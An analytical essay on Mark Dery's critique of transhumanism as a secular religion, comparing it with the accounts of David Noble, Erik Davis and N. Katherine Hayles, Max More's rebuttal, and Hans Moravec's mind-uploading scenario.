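# Mark Dery and the critique of transhumanism as a secular religion

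## Dery's argument that technology had become a promise of deliverance

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological constraints such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. Most of its supporters regard it as an offshoot of science and secular humanism. Critics have often called it a secular religion, meaning a movement without gods that serves the functions of a religion, such as promising salvation or giving history an end point. Mark Dery, an American cultural critic, made an early version of this criticism in *Escape Velocity*, a survey of computer subcultures that Grove Press published in February 1996.

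Three related books followed within three years. The historian David Noble traced the promise back to medieval Christianity in *The Religion of Technology* (1997), and the journalist Erik Davis compared it with ancient Gnosticism in *TechGnosis* (1998). In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles asked how people had come to think of information as something that could exist without a body. Dery's worry was the most directly political of the four. He thought that dreams of godlike machines and mind uploading (the proposed transfer of a person's mind to a computer, which most 1990s texts call "downloading") drew attention away from problems that people would have to solve together here on Earth.

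### The extropians and the magazines

Dery had written for *Wired* and *Mondo 2000*, which were more or less the house magazines of the culture he was attacking. A 1996 biography from Ars Electronica, an Austrian festival of electronic art, lists both alongside *The New York Times* and *Rolling Stone*. *Mondo 2000* mixed computers with psychedelic drugs and New Age mysticism, while *Wired* mixed them with free-market economics. Both magazines owed something to the 1960s, and the book's first chapter follows the counterculture from its early hostility to machines to its later infatuation with them. In *Lost in Cyberspace* (1997), her review for MIT Technology Review, Ellen Spertus recalled that Timothy Leary's old advice to turn on, tune in and drop out had become "Turn on, boot up, and jack in".

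The extropians were the most systematic believers. Their largely libertarian transhumanist movement formed around the philosopher Max More and the magazine *Extropy*, named after a word coined as the opposite of entropy. More and a fellow graduate student, T.O. Morrow, printed fifty copies of the first issue in 1988. According to *The Extropian Creed*, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000), an e-mail list followed in 1991 and a first conference in 1994, and the magazine had several thousand subscribers by the time it moved to the web in 1997. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the keynote at that first conference and told the audience that robots would inevitably supersede humans.

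In *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, James Hughes (2002) reprints the principles that More drew up for the group in the early 1990s. In the first, "Boundless Expansion", More calls for an unlimited lifespan and the removal of "political, cultural, biological, and psychological limits", so he treats death and government as the same kind of obstacle. In the last, "Spontaneous Order", he commends decentralised, voluntary coordination, which for most extropians meant the market. Hughes, himself a left-wing transhumanist, found this politics a handicap to the movement.

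More had also answered the religious comparison before Dery made it. In his 1990 definition, which Hughes quotes, More describes transhumanism as a class of philosophies that "seek to guide us towards a posthuman condition". A posthuman is a future creature that has outgrown human limits. He adds that transhumanists value existence in this life rather than in a supernatural "afterlife". Because the extropians explicitly objected to being called religious, a critic who calls them that has to argue from what their ideas share with religious ones or from what the ideas do for the people who hold them, and Dery tried both.

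### The argument of the introduction

Escape velocity is the speed an object needs to break free of another object's gravity. Dery uses the term for the feeling, shared by many computer enthusiasts of the time, that technology was about to free them from whatever held them down, whether that was their bodies, the state or the planet.

Dery first cites forecasts. Moravec expected human-level machines by 2010, meaning a large supercomputer with roughly the computing power of a brain, and thought personal computers would reach that level by about 2030. In *Mind Children* (1988) he described a "postbiological" or even "supernatural" future in which humanity's artificial offspring have taken its place. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, forecast that greater-than-human intelligence would appear between 2005 and 2030 and that the human era would end soon afterwards.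 He called this event the Singularity. The physicist Frank Tipler predicted an "Omega Point" at the end of the universe, when intelligence would control all matter and could bring the dead back to life in simulation. Moravec closed a later book with the same idea, as the critic Christopher Dewdney noted in *The Globe and Mail* in 1999.

These forecasts differ considerably in method. Moravec extrapolated from the price of computing and the circuitry of the retina, while Tipler reasoned from cosmology. Dery is interested in the form he sees in both, that of an eschatology, a doctrine of last things such as the end of history, judgement and the life to come. Each forecaster describes a break that ends human history as we know it, and each discusses who or what lives on afterwards. Moravec sometimes used religious language himself. In *Superhumanism*, a profile Charles Platt wrote for *Wired*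 in October 1995, Moravec remarked that robots were much more likely to "resurrect us" in the long run than our biological children were.

Dery also draws on Leo Marx, a historian of American culture, who coined the phrase "the rhetoric of the technological sublime" for hymns to progress that rise "like froth on a tide of exuberant self-regard" and wash over every misgiving. Dery argues that, as the millennium approached, this rhetoric was converging with the eschatology that had always structured Western thought, whether as the Second Coming, the capitalist myth of endless progress, or Marxism's predestined victory of the proletariat. The writer Howard Rheingold chose the passage containing this argument for his web page recommending the book.

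Only one of those examples is religious in the ordinary sense, so Dery must mean more than that transhumanists are Christians who have swapped God for a computer. He is describing a habit of thought found in churches, in boardrooms and on the left, to which he himself belongs. This claim is easier to defend than a claim of direct descent from Christianity, which needs a historical chain of evidence. It is also weaker, because if nearly every large story about the future counts as an eschatology, applying the term to one more forecast tells us little about that forecast in particular.

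The argument gets its force from its last step, which moves from the form of the promise to its effect. Dery writes, in a line that Kirkus Reviews quoted, that the rhetoric of escape velocity "seduces us with its promise of a deliverance from human history and mortality". Readers who believe in the deliverance can overlook economic inequality and the ruin of the environment, since neither will matter once they have gone. Dery likens uploading to the rapture of born-again Christians, in which God lifts true believers from the everyday world into the clouds. He calls the whole outlook "a theology of the ejector seat", after a device that saves the pilot but not the aircraft.

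Six years later, Hughes described the same mechanism from within the movement. He wrote that the Singularity appeals to libertarians partly because, like the Second Coming, it does not require "any specific collective action".

Still, Dery is making a causal claim, and he supports it with quotations. He offers no evidence that readers of *Extropy* voted less, gave less or cared less about pollution than comparable people who had never heard of uploading. A prediction can also resemble the Book of Revelation and still come true, in which case the people who paid attention to it were not distracted. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, the essayist Gwern (2026) speaks of Moravec's "vindication" on the importance of computing power. Dery's complaint still partly holds, since poverty and pollution do not go away when a hardware forecast proves correct. But "escapism" is a much less fitting word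 if the future people were supposedly escaping into arrives.

### A worked example: Terence McKenna

Dery gave his clearest demonstration of the method in *Building a Progressive, Pragmatic Futurism*, an e-mail interview with the Dutch media critic Geert Lovink (1996). He applied it to Terence McKenna, an American lecturer and writer on psychedelic plants who had a large following among computer enthusiasts. Lovink had complained that nobody was criticizing the New Age as Feuerbach, Marx and Nietzsche had criticized Christianity, and that there was no "Anti-McKenna", a role Dery volunteered to take.

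McKenna taught that hallucinogenic mushrooms triggered the emergence of language in early humans. He reported visions of "fractal geometric spaces made of light" and held that history was being drawn towards the "transcendental object at the end of time". Dery says these ideas demand a great deal of credulity as science but have "almost conventional contours" as theology. The mushroom story corresponds to the Fall, the visions to Saul's conversion on the road to Damascus, and the object at the end of time to the Eschaton, the final event foretold in the Book of Revelation.

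The third match is very close, since in both cases a final event gives all earlier history its direction. The second is reasonable, but sudden visions that change a life appear in so many traditions that the match is hardly specific to Christianity. The first is the loosest. In both stories somebody eats something and gains a new kind of knowledge, but Genesis treats the result as a catastrophe, while in Dery's account McKenna's mushrooms gave our ancestors speech.

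McKenna is also a rather easy target. He was a visionary by profession and talked like one, so a religious reading does little to discredit him. Dery even says that taking the theories literally does McKenna a disservice. Moravec and Vinge, however, offered arguments with numbers that an opponent can check. Showing that McKenna's system works as theology does not show that theirs does, though it can at most give readers a pattern to look for.

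Lovink went on to ask whether cyberculture needed a "radical, digital atheism". Dery replied that logic and "engaged, embodied politics" would be enough. One belief he thought logic could dispose of came from John Perry Barlow, the Grateful Dead lyricist and internet activist, who held that a planetary mind would "come alive" once the number of people online equalled the number of neurons in a human brain. A brain has around 86 billion neurons, and the world in 1996 had fewer than six billion people, far too few to meet Barlow's condition. Dery objects to people believing things without evidence, and to what they then stop doing, but he does not seem troubled by religion as such.

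### "Largely irrelevant"

Dery's best single piece of evidence is his 1993 interview with Moravec, in which he asked what the coming robots would mean socially and economically. Goertzel described the exchange in a 1996 post to the extropians' mailing list, headed *Re: Extropianism in the media*. He summarized Dery's question as being about the billions of poor people who did not even own computers.

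Moravec replied that the socioeconomic implications were "largely irrelevant". He said humans were going to be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket", whatever they did. Unhappy lives and horrible deaths had always been part of life on Earth, and what counted in the long run was "what's left over". He asked whether it mattered to anyone now that the dinosaurs had died out. Dery said that he would not draw a parallel between failed reptiles and the people at the bottom of the economic ladder, and Moravec answered that he would.

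Moravec's answer was probably worth keeping because the argument of Dery's introduction depends on a link between believing in technological deliverance and losing interest in politics. Moravec, a leading believer, makes that link himself in reply to a direct question. He compares the human race to the part of a rocket that falls away, using the same image as Dery's title.

Relying too heavily on Moravec's remarks would be a mistake. Goertzel, who found them disturbing and opposed the politics behind them, thought that Moravec was playing devil's advocate. Moravec also did not always talk this way. When the artist Dike Blair interviewed him about the unemployment that robots would cause, he discussed a socioeconomic issue, pensions for the people they put out of work.

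The exchange also fits poorly with Dery's general claim that the promise of rescue hides social problems from view. Moravec saw the problem and ranked it low, because he thought that the distant future would dwarf the present and that our machines would be the ones living in it. That is a moral position, and its conclusion more or less follows from its premises. To answer it, a critic has to explain why the suffering of people alive today should weigh more than Moravec allows, or why machine successors should count for less. Pointing out that the view resembles a religion does neither. By Goertzel's account, Dery found the reply unconscionable. Many readers will agree, but that reaction does not refute Moravec's premises.

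### What Dery does not say

Dery was not an enemy of technology, though later readers could easily take him for one. In *Wild Nature* (1996), an essay for Ars Electronica, he attacked both Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people with homemade bombs and wanted to bring down industrial society, and the opposite camp, the circle around *Wired*. Kaczynski appealed to wilderness as the natural state of human beings, and *Wired*'s executive editor, Kevin Kelly, described the deregulated economy as a kind of ecosystem. Dery thought both were presenting a political preference as a law of nature so that nobody could argue with it.

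The same essay extends the idea of a secular faith to belief in the free market. Dery quotes a statement from *Wired*'s editors that everyone on the planet now believed in the free market "like they believe in gravity" and that politics was becoming obsolete. He takes this as the view of a true believer, confident that "history has a telos, and it's going his way". This eschatology is economic and doesn't involve uploading. It is arguably a better example of a secular faith than the extropians' beliefs, because its believers say outright that politics is over.

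Dery admitted that posthumanism appealed to him too. When Rheingold asked him about its fun side, he answered with relish. He imagined doing barrel rolls through cyberspace without a body, and having a mind that could hold all human knowledge and jump in a picosecond from the diameter of John F. Kennedy's exit wound to the number of glial cells in Einstein's brain. He especially liked O.B. Hardison's picture of a human consciousness traveling past the rim of the universe in a space probe. But he also asked what people would lose. He was haunted by *The Silicon Man*, a novel by Charles Platt, who also profiled Moravec, in which a man uploaded against his will understands that he will never again hold his wife and child. Dery added, "Leftist intellectuals can find a cloud for every silver lining, can't we?"

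Dery told Lovink that in place of the ejector seat he wanted a "progressive, pragmatic futurism" that would bring the conversation about technology back to "the noisy, dirty here and now". He said little more about what it would involve. A few years later he told the interviewer Roy Christopher that nobody was going to stop the world so that we could get off, and that people would have to learn to be "moral animals" in the middle of the acceleration. This rules out both withdrawing from technology and leaving everything to the market, but it leaves room for many incompatible policies.

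Lovink suspected that Dery was unsure how seriously to take the prophets, but Dery replied that he took them as seriously as those "who move the joysticks of power" did. This is a sensible test, and the extropians of 1996 did not obviously pass it. Dery's evidence concerned other people: management gurus with enormous lecture fees, lobbyists who wrote legislation, and the futurist Alvin Toffler and his admirer Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House. Four years later, Goertzel still saw the extropians as a fringe group with very little chance of imposing its ideas on anyone. By Dery's own standard, then, he had reason in 1996 to be alarmed by the free-market futurists but mostly just curious about the uploaders, though the book tends not to distinguish between them.

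### Two reviews

Spertus, who was finishing a doctorate in computer science at MIT, liked the book. She thought most writing on cyberculture was either a rant or a rave, and that Dery had avoided both by showing that people's reactions to computers came less from the machines' novelty than from very old drives, including the fear of death. She noted that he offered no solutions, but forgave him because she thought jolting readers out of escapism was a step in the right direction.

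The Australian information systems researcher Roger Clarke (1996), in *Roger Clarke's Book Review of 'Escape Velocity'*, was much less patient. By his count, the supposed theme appears on only twelve of the book's 376 pages (10 to 17 and 316 to 319). He suspected that an editor had wanted a veneer over disconnected essays. The count is a bit harsh, because the long first chapter is about the mingling of technology and mysticism and, according to Lovink, concludes that "The Sacred is alive and well inside the machine". But Clarke is right that industrial music, robot battles, body art and cybersex fill most of the middle of the book, and that Dery treats scattered outliers as a trend.

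Clarke's other objection, which is harder to dismiss, was that Dery kept raising political questions, such as what these technologies will do to the elderly poor of South Central Los Angeles, and then leaving them "hanging in the air". Dery had criticized the founders of *Mondo 2000* for having no wish to change the system. Clarke thought Dery had the same fault, because he described and interpreted the scene but offered nothing anyone could act on. Rome was burning, Clarke wrote, and there was real work to be done. He still recommended the book as a must-read for people trying to work out where the new networks were heading.

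## Whether the promise descends from Christianity or from Gnosticism

Dery pointed to likenesses between technological and religious hopes but spent little time on how one might have grown out of the other. David Noble and Erik Davis each wrote a whole book on that question and reached different answers. Noble traced the technological hopes to Christianity, in a continuous line from the ninth century to the AI laboratories of the twentieth. Davis traced them to a looser group of heretics and magicians, including the Gnostics of late antiquity, who thought of the material world as a prison. The two accounts are hard to reconcile because Christians have generally held that God made a good world which human beings then spoiled, whereas the Gnostics blamed the world's flaws on its maker.

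Noble also rejected the term "secular religion". As Scialabba pointed out in *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan*, Noble meant "literally and historically" that technology and Christian belief grew up together and never separated, not that technology resembles a religion or has become a new one. Unlike Dery's comparison, which can be apt or strained, Noble's claim is about the past and can be disproved with historical evidence.

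### From Adam's likeness to "The Immortal Mind"

Noble begins with the Book of Genesis, in which God makes Adam in his own image. In the traditional Christian reading, Adam's sin damaged that likeness. Early Christians mostly saw crafts and tools as a comfort for fallen people that did not affect their salvation.

Noble traces the change to the court of Charlemagne's grandson, Charles the Bald, where the philosopher John Scotus Erigena taught that the mechanical arts were "man's links with the Divine". According to Felix Stalder's review of *The Religion of Technology*, the reasoning was that Adam had known nature completely, the Fall had obscured this knowledge, and people could recover some of it by studying and practising the arts. Work at a forge or a mill therefore made a person a little more like God again. In Noble's account, the Benedictine monks put this into practice by building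 watermills, windmills and forges.

Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot, added urgency. He believed that history was entering its last age and that knowledge would increase as the end approached. A century later, the Oxford philosopher Roger Bacon combined the two ideas. He saw the progress of the arts as both a restoration of humanity's lost divinity and a sign that God's kingdom was near. L. M. Sacasas quotes the key passage in The Frailest Thing's *Revisiting "The Religion of Technology"*. From then on, a believer could take a new invention as evidence that the prophecy was coming true.

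According to Noble, by the seventeenth century Protestantism was meant to repair the spiritual damage of the Fall and science the material damage. Trotter (1998) notes in *The Religion of Technology* that Francis Bacon, a prominent promoter of the new science, called men "mortal gods" and predicted that they would create new species. Noble then follows the idea through the Freemasons to the engineers of France and the United States. He ends with Edward Bellamy, the American novelist who imagined the year 2000 as a heaven on earth with better factories, electric lighting and credit cards.

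The second half of Noble's *The Religion of Technology* (1999) covers four twentieth-century projects: atomic weapons, space exploration, artificial intelligence and genetic engineering. The AI chapter, "The Immortal Mind", starts with Descartes, who thought the body "always a hindrance to the mind in its thinking". If thought is the divine part of a person and does not need the body, someone who can write down the rules of thought might be able to move it into something better than the body. Noble traces this hope through George Boole's algebra of logic to Alan Turing, Marvin Minsky and finally Moravec, who remarks that with enough scattered copies of ourselves "our permanent death would be unlikely".

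In The Frailest Thing's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*, Sacasas cites another exchange from the chapter. Daniel Crevier, a historian of AI, had argued that belief in life after death is compatible with the view that the mind arises from physical processes, because a machine could take over from the brain. Noble commented, "Christ was resurrected in a new body; why not a machine?"

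Noble's argument for Christian descent is weaker here. The likeness that medieval monks hoped to recover consisted of knowledge and mastery of nature, and they pursued it through manual work, whereas Moravec wants to get the mind out of the body. Noble relies on Descartes to connect the two, but Descartes's complaint about the body sounds more like Plato than Genesis. Some of the chapter's material also isn't Christian. According to Stalder, Noble was amused to find that John von Neumann, Norbert Wiener and Minsky all believed they were descended from Rabbi Löw of Prague, who in Jewish legend brought a clay golem to life. Trotter also recounts how the founders of the field worked on wartime codes, the atomic bomb and Cold War military contracts. The armed forces had reasons to fund this research that had nothing to do with restoring Adam's likeness to God.

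### Which came first

Michael Barnes, a professor of religious studies at the University of Dayton, disagreed with Noble. In Metanexus' *Review of David F. Noble's "The Religion of Technology"*, he argued that people wanted better tools regardless of religion and only afterwards defended them in whatever terms their culture respected. In medieval Europe those terms were Christian, and an inventor who didn't use them could be accused of worldliness or even magic.

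This is a serious problem for Noble's method, because his main evidence is quotations in which medieval writers on technology use religious language. They would have used it whether Christianity drove invention or they merely needed the church's approval, so adding more quotations cannot settle which explanation is right.

Barnes notes that the horse collar, the spread of windmills and new ways of making glass all came before Joachim, but this doesn't rule out the influence of Erigena, who lived three centuries before Joachim. Noble himself seems unsure why attitudes changed. One possibility, in Scialabba's summary of Noble's book, is that the horse collar and the iron plow had transformed daily life north of the Alps. If so, inventions changed the theology, which is more or less what Barnes suspected. The new theology could still have encouraged later inventors, but then religion and technology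 would have influenced each other, and religion would no longer be the source.

Comparisons with other places would have helped more, but Noble made few. Trotter observes that Noble leaves out ancient Greece and the medieval Islamic world and mentions the Soviet space program only in passing. The brief treatment of the Soviet program is particularly awkward because an officially atheist state put the first satellite and the first human into orbit. Stalder was surprised that Noble ignored Max Weber, the sociologist who had compared the effects of different Christian doctrines on economic life.

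The American program did have many believers. Buzz Aldrin, a Presbyterian, asked for radio silence after landing on the moon and took communion from a small kit his pastor had given him. Nobody required this, so it was not the protective piety that Barnes describes. But his devotion doesn't show that the program depended on believers, and Barnes complains that Noble never indicates what proportion of the engineers and astronauts thought this way. Sacasas defends Noble by suggesting that projects on this scale need a motive stronger than a whim, perhaps something like religious devotion. His own example, however, is Apollo, and he names the Cold War as its motive.

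Barnes also oversimplifies in concluding that religious ages justify technology in religious terms and less religious ages do not. Roboticists in the 1980s did not need the church's approval, yet Moravec still wrote about a "supernatural" future. Noble's evidence supports a modest version of his thesis, that Christianity gave Western engineers a vocabulary and gave some of them a motive, but not his claim that the whole enterprise has been essentially religious from the beginning.

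### Davis, the Gnostics and the magicians

Davis and Dery knew each other's work. Dery edited *Flame Wars*, the 1994 Duke University Press collection that included Davis's first essay on the subject, *Techgnosis* (1994), and he thanked Davis in *Escape Velocity*. Dery later endorsed Davis's book *TechGnosis*, calling its author a "true believer in the politics of myth" who was "mindful, nonetheless, of the social issues". *The god of the information age is a trickster* (Sirius, 1998), a Salon interview with Davis about the book, names Dery among the writers who had already explored the subject.

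Gnosticism is a modern name for a group of religious teachings from the early centuries AD. They differ in detail, but in the version Davis describes, an ignorant or malicious lesser god rules the material world, and the true God is far away. Each human soul contains a spark of divine light that has forgotten where it came from. Gnosis (Greek for "knowledge") wakes the spark and shows it the way back.

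Davis focuses on the idea that the rescue arrives as information. His best example is the "Hymn of the Pearl", in which a prince travels to Egypt to take a pearl from a serpent. The Egyptians drug him and he forgets who he is. A letter from his parents wakes him, and he finds its words were already written on his heart. Davis points out that the poem has far more lines about messages than about the struggle with the serpent. He compares the spark in the soul to a radio transponder that lies dormant until the right signal reaches it.

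Davis also includes Renaissance magicians, who belonged to the related Hermetic tradition. They often liked the world and wanted to know everything in it. Trithemius, a German abbot, wrote a book of demonic incantations that later scholars recognized as encryption schemes, and he promised that an angel would deliver messages anywhere within 24 hours. Davis compares this to *True Names*, a novella by Vernor Vinge, who later forecast the Singularity. In the novella, hackers who call themselves warlocks briefly take over the world's networks. They can follow every aircraft and every loan, and they feel that they have become gods.

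In 1994 Davis was looking only for "a network of resonances", not "lines of influence", and he conceded that comparing angelic realms with cyberspace was "intellectually suspect" because their mathematics had so little in common. He does identify one real ancestor, Ramon Lull, a medieval philosopher who combined concepts by turning lettered wheels and so anticipated symbolic logic. But Lull passed on a technique, which later logicians could use without sharing his hope of knowing the mind of God.

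By 1998 Davis was less cautious, telling Sirius that modern technology "is built on premodern dreams", meaning both Christian hopes for a New Jerusalem and animist ideas about electricity. The critic Simon Reynolds, in a review on ReynoldsRetro (2017), quoted a similar line from the book, that "magic is technology's unconscious". If these are causal claims, Barnes's objection applies to them as it does to Noble's.

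The Gnostic comparison also has a problem. Krueger (2005), in *Gnosis in Cyberspace?*, checked it against the writings of Moravec, Minsky, Tipler and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The four writers don't despise the body, and especially sex, as Gnostics did. They consider the body obsolete, like vinyl records after the compact disc, and several of them look forward to virtual bodies with a lot of virtual sex. They are materialists who want to turn the universe into a thinking machine, while a Gnostic wants to leave it for a better realm that already exists. Krueger concludes that their reasoning is utilitarian, because they want minds that process more information.

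He is right about the doctrine. His findings bear less on Davis's 1994 claim, because two stories can resemble each other even if their tellers disagree about physical matter. But the resemblance is then only between the stories, and it explains little about why anyone wants to upload a mind.

### Ancestry and truth

Even if Noble were right about every step in the history he traces, the hopes it leads to could still come true. The believers he describes include Isaac Newton, who thought he was uncovering the mind of the creator, and nobody rejects the law of gravitation for that reason. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to judge a belief by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it.

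The origin of a belief matters when nothing else supports it. If Moravec expected uploading only because he had picked up a longing for heaven as a child, that would be a good reason to ignore him. But he also had arguments about brains and computing power, which a critic has to answer separately.

Noble's argument depends more than the other two authors' on the hopes being false. The Frailest Thing reproduces his closing warning, in another historian's words, that by "striving for the impossible" we risk destroying the good life we could have. But a thousand years of religious history cannot show that machine minds or very long lives are impossible. Noble also says that these technologies have failed to meet basic human needs because they were never really about meeting them. That was an odd claim to make about genetic engineering in 1997, when it had been supplying diabetics with human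 insulin for more than a decade.

Noble has a stronger point about who benefits. He writes that the promise of godlike perfection "was never meant to be universal", and an elite that kept immortality for itself would be a problem even if the technology worked perfectly. He wanted to separate technology from salvation and redirect engineers "toward more worldly and humane ends", but Trotter found him vague about how anyone would do this.

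In Linda Castellani's online discussion *Erik Davis* (2000), Davis explained that he cared more about how belief systems work than about whether they are true, so his account doesn't require the hopes he describes to be false. He was also fond of some of these belief systems. In *Techgnosis Afterword* (2015), he describes himself in the 1990s as a "pagan dabbler", though by 2015 Silicon Valley's rhetoric and corporate surveillance had alienated him. He recommends a "middle way" between reason and mystery. He doubts that exposing a myth makes it go away, whereas Noble and Dery both wrote as though exposure would help.

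Dery needs an intermediate claim, that deliverance will come too late, or for too few people, to excuse neglecting the present. His complaint about politics can hold even if the transhumanists' forecast is correct, but his image of an ejector seat loses most of its force if the seat has room for everybody.

Dery's argument does not depend on a Christian origin, and he does not seem to have cared much which origin he invoked. He compared uploading to the rapture, but he also told Lovink that "neo-gnostic" ideas were seeping into cyberculture. His own explanation is psychological. It rests on the fear of death, to which MIT Technology Review's summary adds unmet spiritual needs and a failure to understand computers. People outside Christianity also fear death, so his explanation could hold even if Noble's history is wrong. It is hard to test, though, because nearly everyone fears death and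 very few people became extropians.

Transhumanists give their own account of their origins. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* describes the movement's roots in a rational humanism that relied on science and critical reason instead of revelation, and it names Francis Bacon, Newton, Locke and Kant. Bacon and Newton appear in both the religious and the secular accounts. Both sides have a fair claim to them, because the two men took science and theology equally seriously.

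### Max More's reply

According to More, the critics had misdescribed what extropians hoped for. In a column he started in the online magazine *Feed* in 2000, Davis wrote of the extropians' "almost adolescent hatred of limitations". The magazine took four months to publish More's response and cut most of it, so he posted the full text to a mailing list. In that text, *Transhumanists vs. Mysterians on The Posthuman Condition*, More (2000) called paradise "an old myth for those weary of living". He wrote that paradise and perfection belonged to religion and that extropians expected neither. They wanted continual progress and did not imagine that conflict and struggle would ever end. This was standard extropian doctrine, and the principles that Goertzel quotes also favor "improvement rather than a static utopia".

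More's reply does the most damage to Noble's argument. The tradition Noble describes is about restoration, with technology recovering the perfection that Adam had and humanity lost. More regards human nature as the flawed product of mindless evolution, so for him there is no original perfection to recover. Noble could respond that many technologists inherit the religious impulse without knowing it, and his book does say that a "secularized vocabulary" can hide it. But if professing the faith and denying it both count as evidence of it, no transhumanist could show him to be wrong. Noble could still point out that an indefinitely long life comes first on More's list of improvements.

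More fairly complained that Davis had called opponents of ageing and death adolescent without explaining why they were mistaken. He also objected to the phrase "technological perfectionism" in *TechGnosis*. But he barely addressed Davis's main subject, which was imagery, and his own reply uses religious imagery, if only as figures of speech. He writes that science is replacing "the darkness of self-ignorance with the light of self-knowledge", which a Gnostic could have written, and wonders whether his opponents are afraid to eat from the tree of knowledge, an image from Genesis.

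Max More could also speak only for the extropians. Tipler identified his Omega Point with God, and Moravec looked forward to "an eternity of pure cerebration", which sounds much like a final state.

More's reply affects Dery's critique the least. Dery's list of eschatologies already included the myth of endless progress, so the correction only moves the extropians from one item on the list to another. People can neglect the present as easily for a future of endless improvement as for paradise. More did say that extropians wanted better economic and social processes, though he also admitted that until recently they had stressed the benefits of new technology over its dangers.

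## Whether a mind can leave the body

Noble and Davis asked where the hope of uploading came from, which leaves open whether uploading is possible. Hayles, who has degrees in chemistry and English, thought the hope rested on a mistake about information. She began her book after reading a passage in Moravec's *Mind Children* that struck her as a nightmare.

### The robot surgeon

In *After Life*, an article he adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) describes the operation in detail. The patient is awake, with only the skull anesthetized. A robot surgeon opens it and lays a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments map the chemistry of the first few millimeters and record the pulses passing between the neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements to write a program that imitates that layer, then adjusts the program until its signals almost perfectly match those of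 the real tissue.

The patient then gets a button. While he holds it down, electrodes override the tissue's signals to its neighbors and send the program's output instead. If he feels no difference when he presses and releases the button, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, sucks away the idle cells and starts on the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty and the old body dies. The patient opens his eyes in "a shiny new body of the style, color, and material of your choice". He can think a thousand times faster, keep backup copies on tape and travel between planets as a laser signal.

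Engineering aside, the story depends on several premises. A program must be able to reproduce all of brain tissue's effects on the tissue around it. Running the program must produce experience as well as the behavior that normally goes with it. And whoever wakes up must be the patient, not a replica with the patient's memories. According to Weiss's summary in *Posthuman Pleasures*, Moravec accepts the last premise because he thinks a person consists of the pattern and process in the head, and that the machinery supporting them doesn't matter.

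### How information lost its body

Hayles (1999), in *How We Became Posthuman*, wondered how anyone as intelligent as Moravec could believe this. She answers with a history that begins in 1948, when Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories defined information as a quantity engineers could measure. In his theory, the information in an event depends only on how improbable it is. If its probability is *p*, learning that it happened provides −log₂ *p* bits. Something that happens nine times in ten carries about 0.15 bits, and something that happens one time in ten carries about 3.3. The number is the same whatever the event means, and whether the news comes by telegraph or on paper.

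Donald MacKay, a British researcher, wanted to measure information by the change a message makes in the person who receives it. That would have kept both meaning and a listener with a body in the theory, but nobody knew how to measure such changes. In *Pernicious Couplings and Living in the Splice*, Murphy recounts from Hayles's book that MacKay's approach remained influential in Britain while Shannon's became the standard in the United States. Shannon often warned that his theory applied only to certain technical problems.

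Other people were less careful. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, grew out of a series of conferences in the 1940s and 1950s. The participants combined Shannon's definition with a model of neurons as devices that process binary signals, and began to describe human beings as information processors. Norbert Wiener, the field's founder, proposed in the 1950s that telegraphing a person was theoretically possible. By the time Moravec wrote, many researchers already thought of the self as a pattern, and patterns can be moved. Hayles thinks uploading looks possible only because its advocates left the body out from the start.

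N. Katherine Hayles traces the belief that a mind can leave the body to an error she calls the "Platonic backhand". A theorist's job is to simplify the messy world into an abstraction, but in this error the theorist then treats the abstraction as the real thing and the messy world as an imperfect version of it.

Hayles is right that Shannon's theory cannot support uploading. Shannon deliberately left out meaning and physical form, so his theory is no evidence that minds can do without them. But Moravec's surgeon relies on the signals between neurons, not on Shannon's theorems. Hayles also insists, correctly, that information "must always be instantiated in a medium", but Moravec never denies this. His patient passes from brain to computer to tape to laser beam and always has some physical carrier. Hayles would have to show that the pattern of the patient's mind cannot survive the transfer,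 and in her opening chapter she mostly expresses disbelief that it could.

Her retelling also omits the most persuasive part of the scenario, which is that Moravec's patient stays conscious throughout and can use the button to check every step. In her version, the robot "purees" the brain and the patient "wakens" to find his consciousness unchanged.

### The magic trick

Hayles finds the same disappearance of the body in Alan Turing's 1950 "imitation game". A judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a human and a machine, and tries to work out which is which. Turing argued that if the judge can't tell, we should accept that machines can think. Hayles compares the test to a magic trick, in which the audience accepts the crucial assumption before anything seems to happen. Once the players are hidden, intelligence has already become a matter of manipulating symbols. She calls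 Moravec's operation the "Moravec test" and regards it as the sequel, designed to show that a machine can hold a human consciousness.

Turing first described the imitation game with a man and a woman. His biographer Andrew Hodges considered this a red herring, since a man who successfully imitates a woman's answers proves nothing about gender. Hayles disagreed, pointing out that Turing presented the two versions as parallel. She might have done better to accept Hodges's point, since it suggests that perhaps a convincing simulation of a person isn't a person either.

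Another, more ordinary reason to hide the players is to stop the judge from marking a machine down for looking like one. Someone could consider the test fair and still believe that thinking requires a body.

### Two meanings of "posthuman"

For More, posthumans belong to the future, and "no one can sensibly claim to be posthuman today". Hayles uses the word for a way of seeing people that already exists. It has four main assumptions:

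- Informational pattern matters more than the material that carries it, and having a biological body is an accident of history.
- Consciousness is a late and minor product of evolution that mistakes itself for the whole show.
- The body is the first prosthesis we learn to use, so replacing parts of it continues a process that began before birth.
- Human beings can be joined seamlessly to intelligent machines, because no essential difference separates bodily existence from computer simulation.

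A person with no implants can be posthuman in this sense. Hayles half-jokingly reports telling herself that her "sleep agent" wants to rest while her "food agent" wants to go to the store. Her title therefore doesn't contradict More, who was talking about future beings.

Hayles says the list is only suggestive. The second item, which treats consciousness as of minor importance, fits Moravec poorly because he wants to save the patient's consciousness.

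Hayles also complains, more surprisingly, that uploaders are not posthuman enough. They preserve what she calls the liberal humanist subject, an independent individual who owns a body much like other property. Her nightmare is a culture of "posthumans who regard their bodies as fashion accessories", and Moravec's choice of style and color fits that very well, but the end of his article doesn't. There, people merge memories until "life, death, and identity will lose their present meaning" and individuals become temporary ripples in a shared stream of knowledge. Nobody is left to own anything, so the result is arguably closer to Hayles's collection of agents than to the liberal individual.

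Hayles takes her alternative to escaping the body largely from Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation on ships and found that the thinking was spread across the crew, their charts and their instruments. When the steering failed on one navy vessel, the crew arrived at a working method for calculating their position before any one of them understood it. Hayles concludes that people can extend themselves with technology without leaving their bodies or dominating everything around them.

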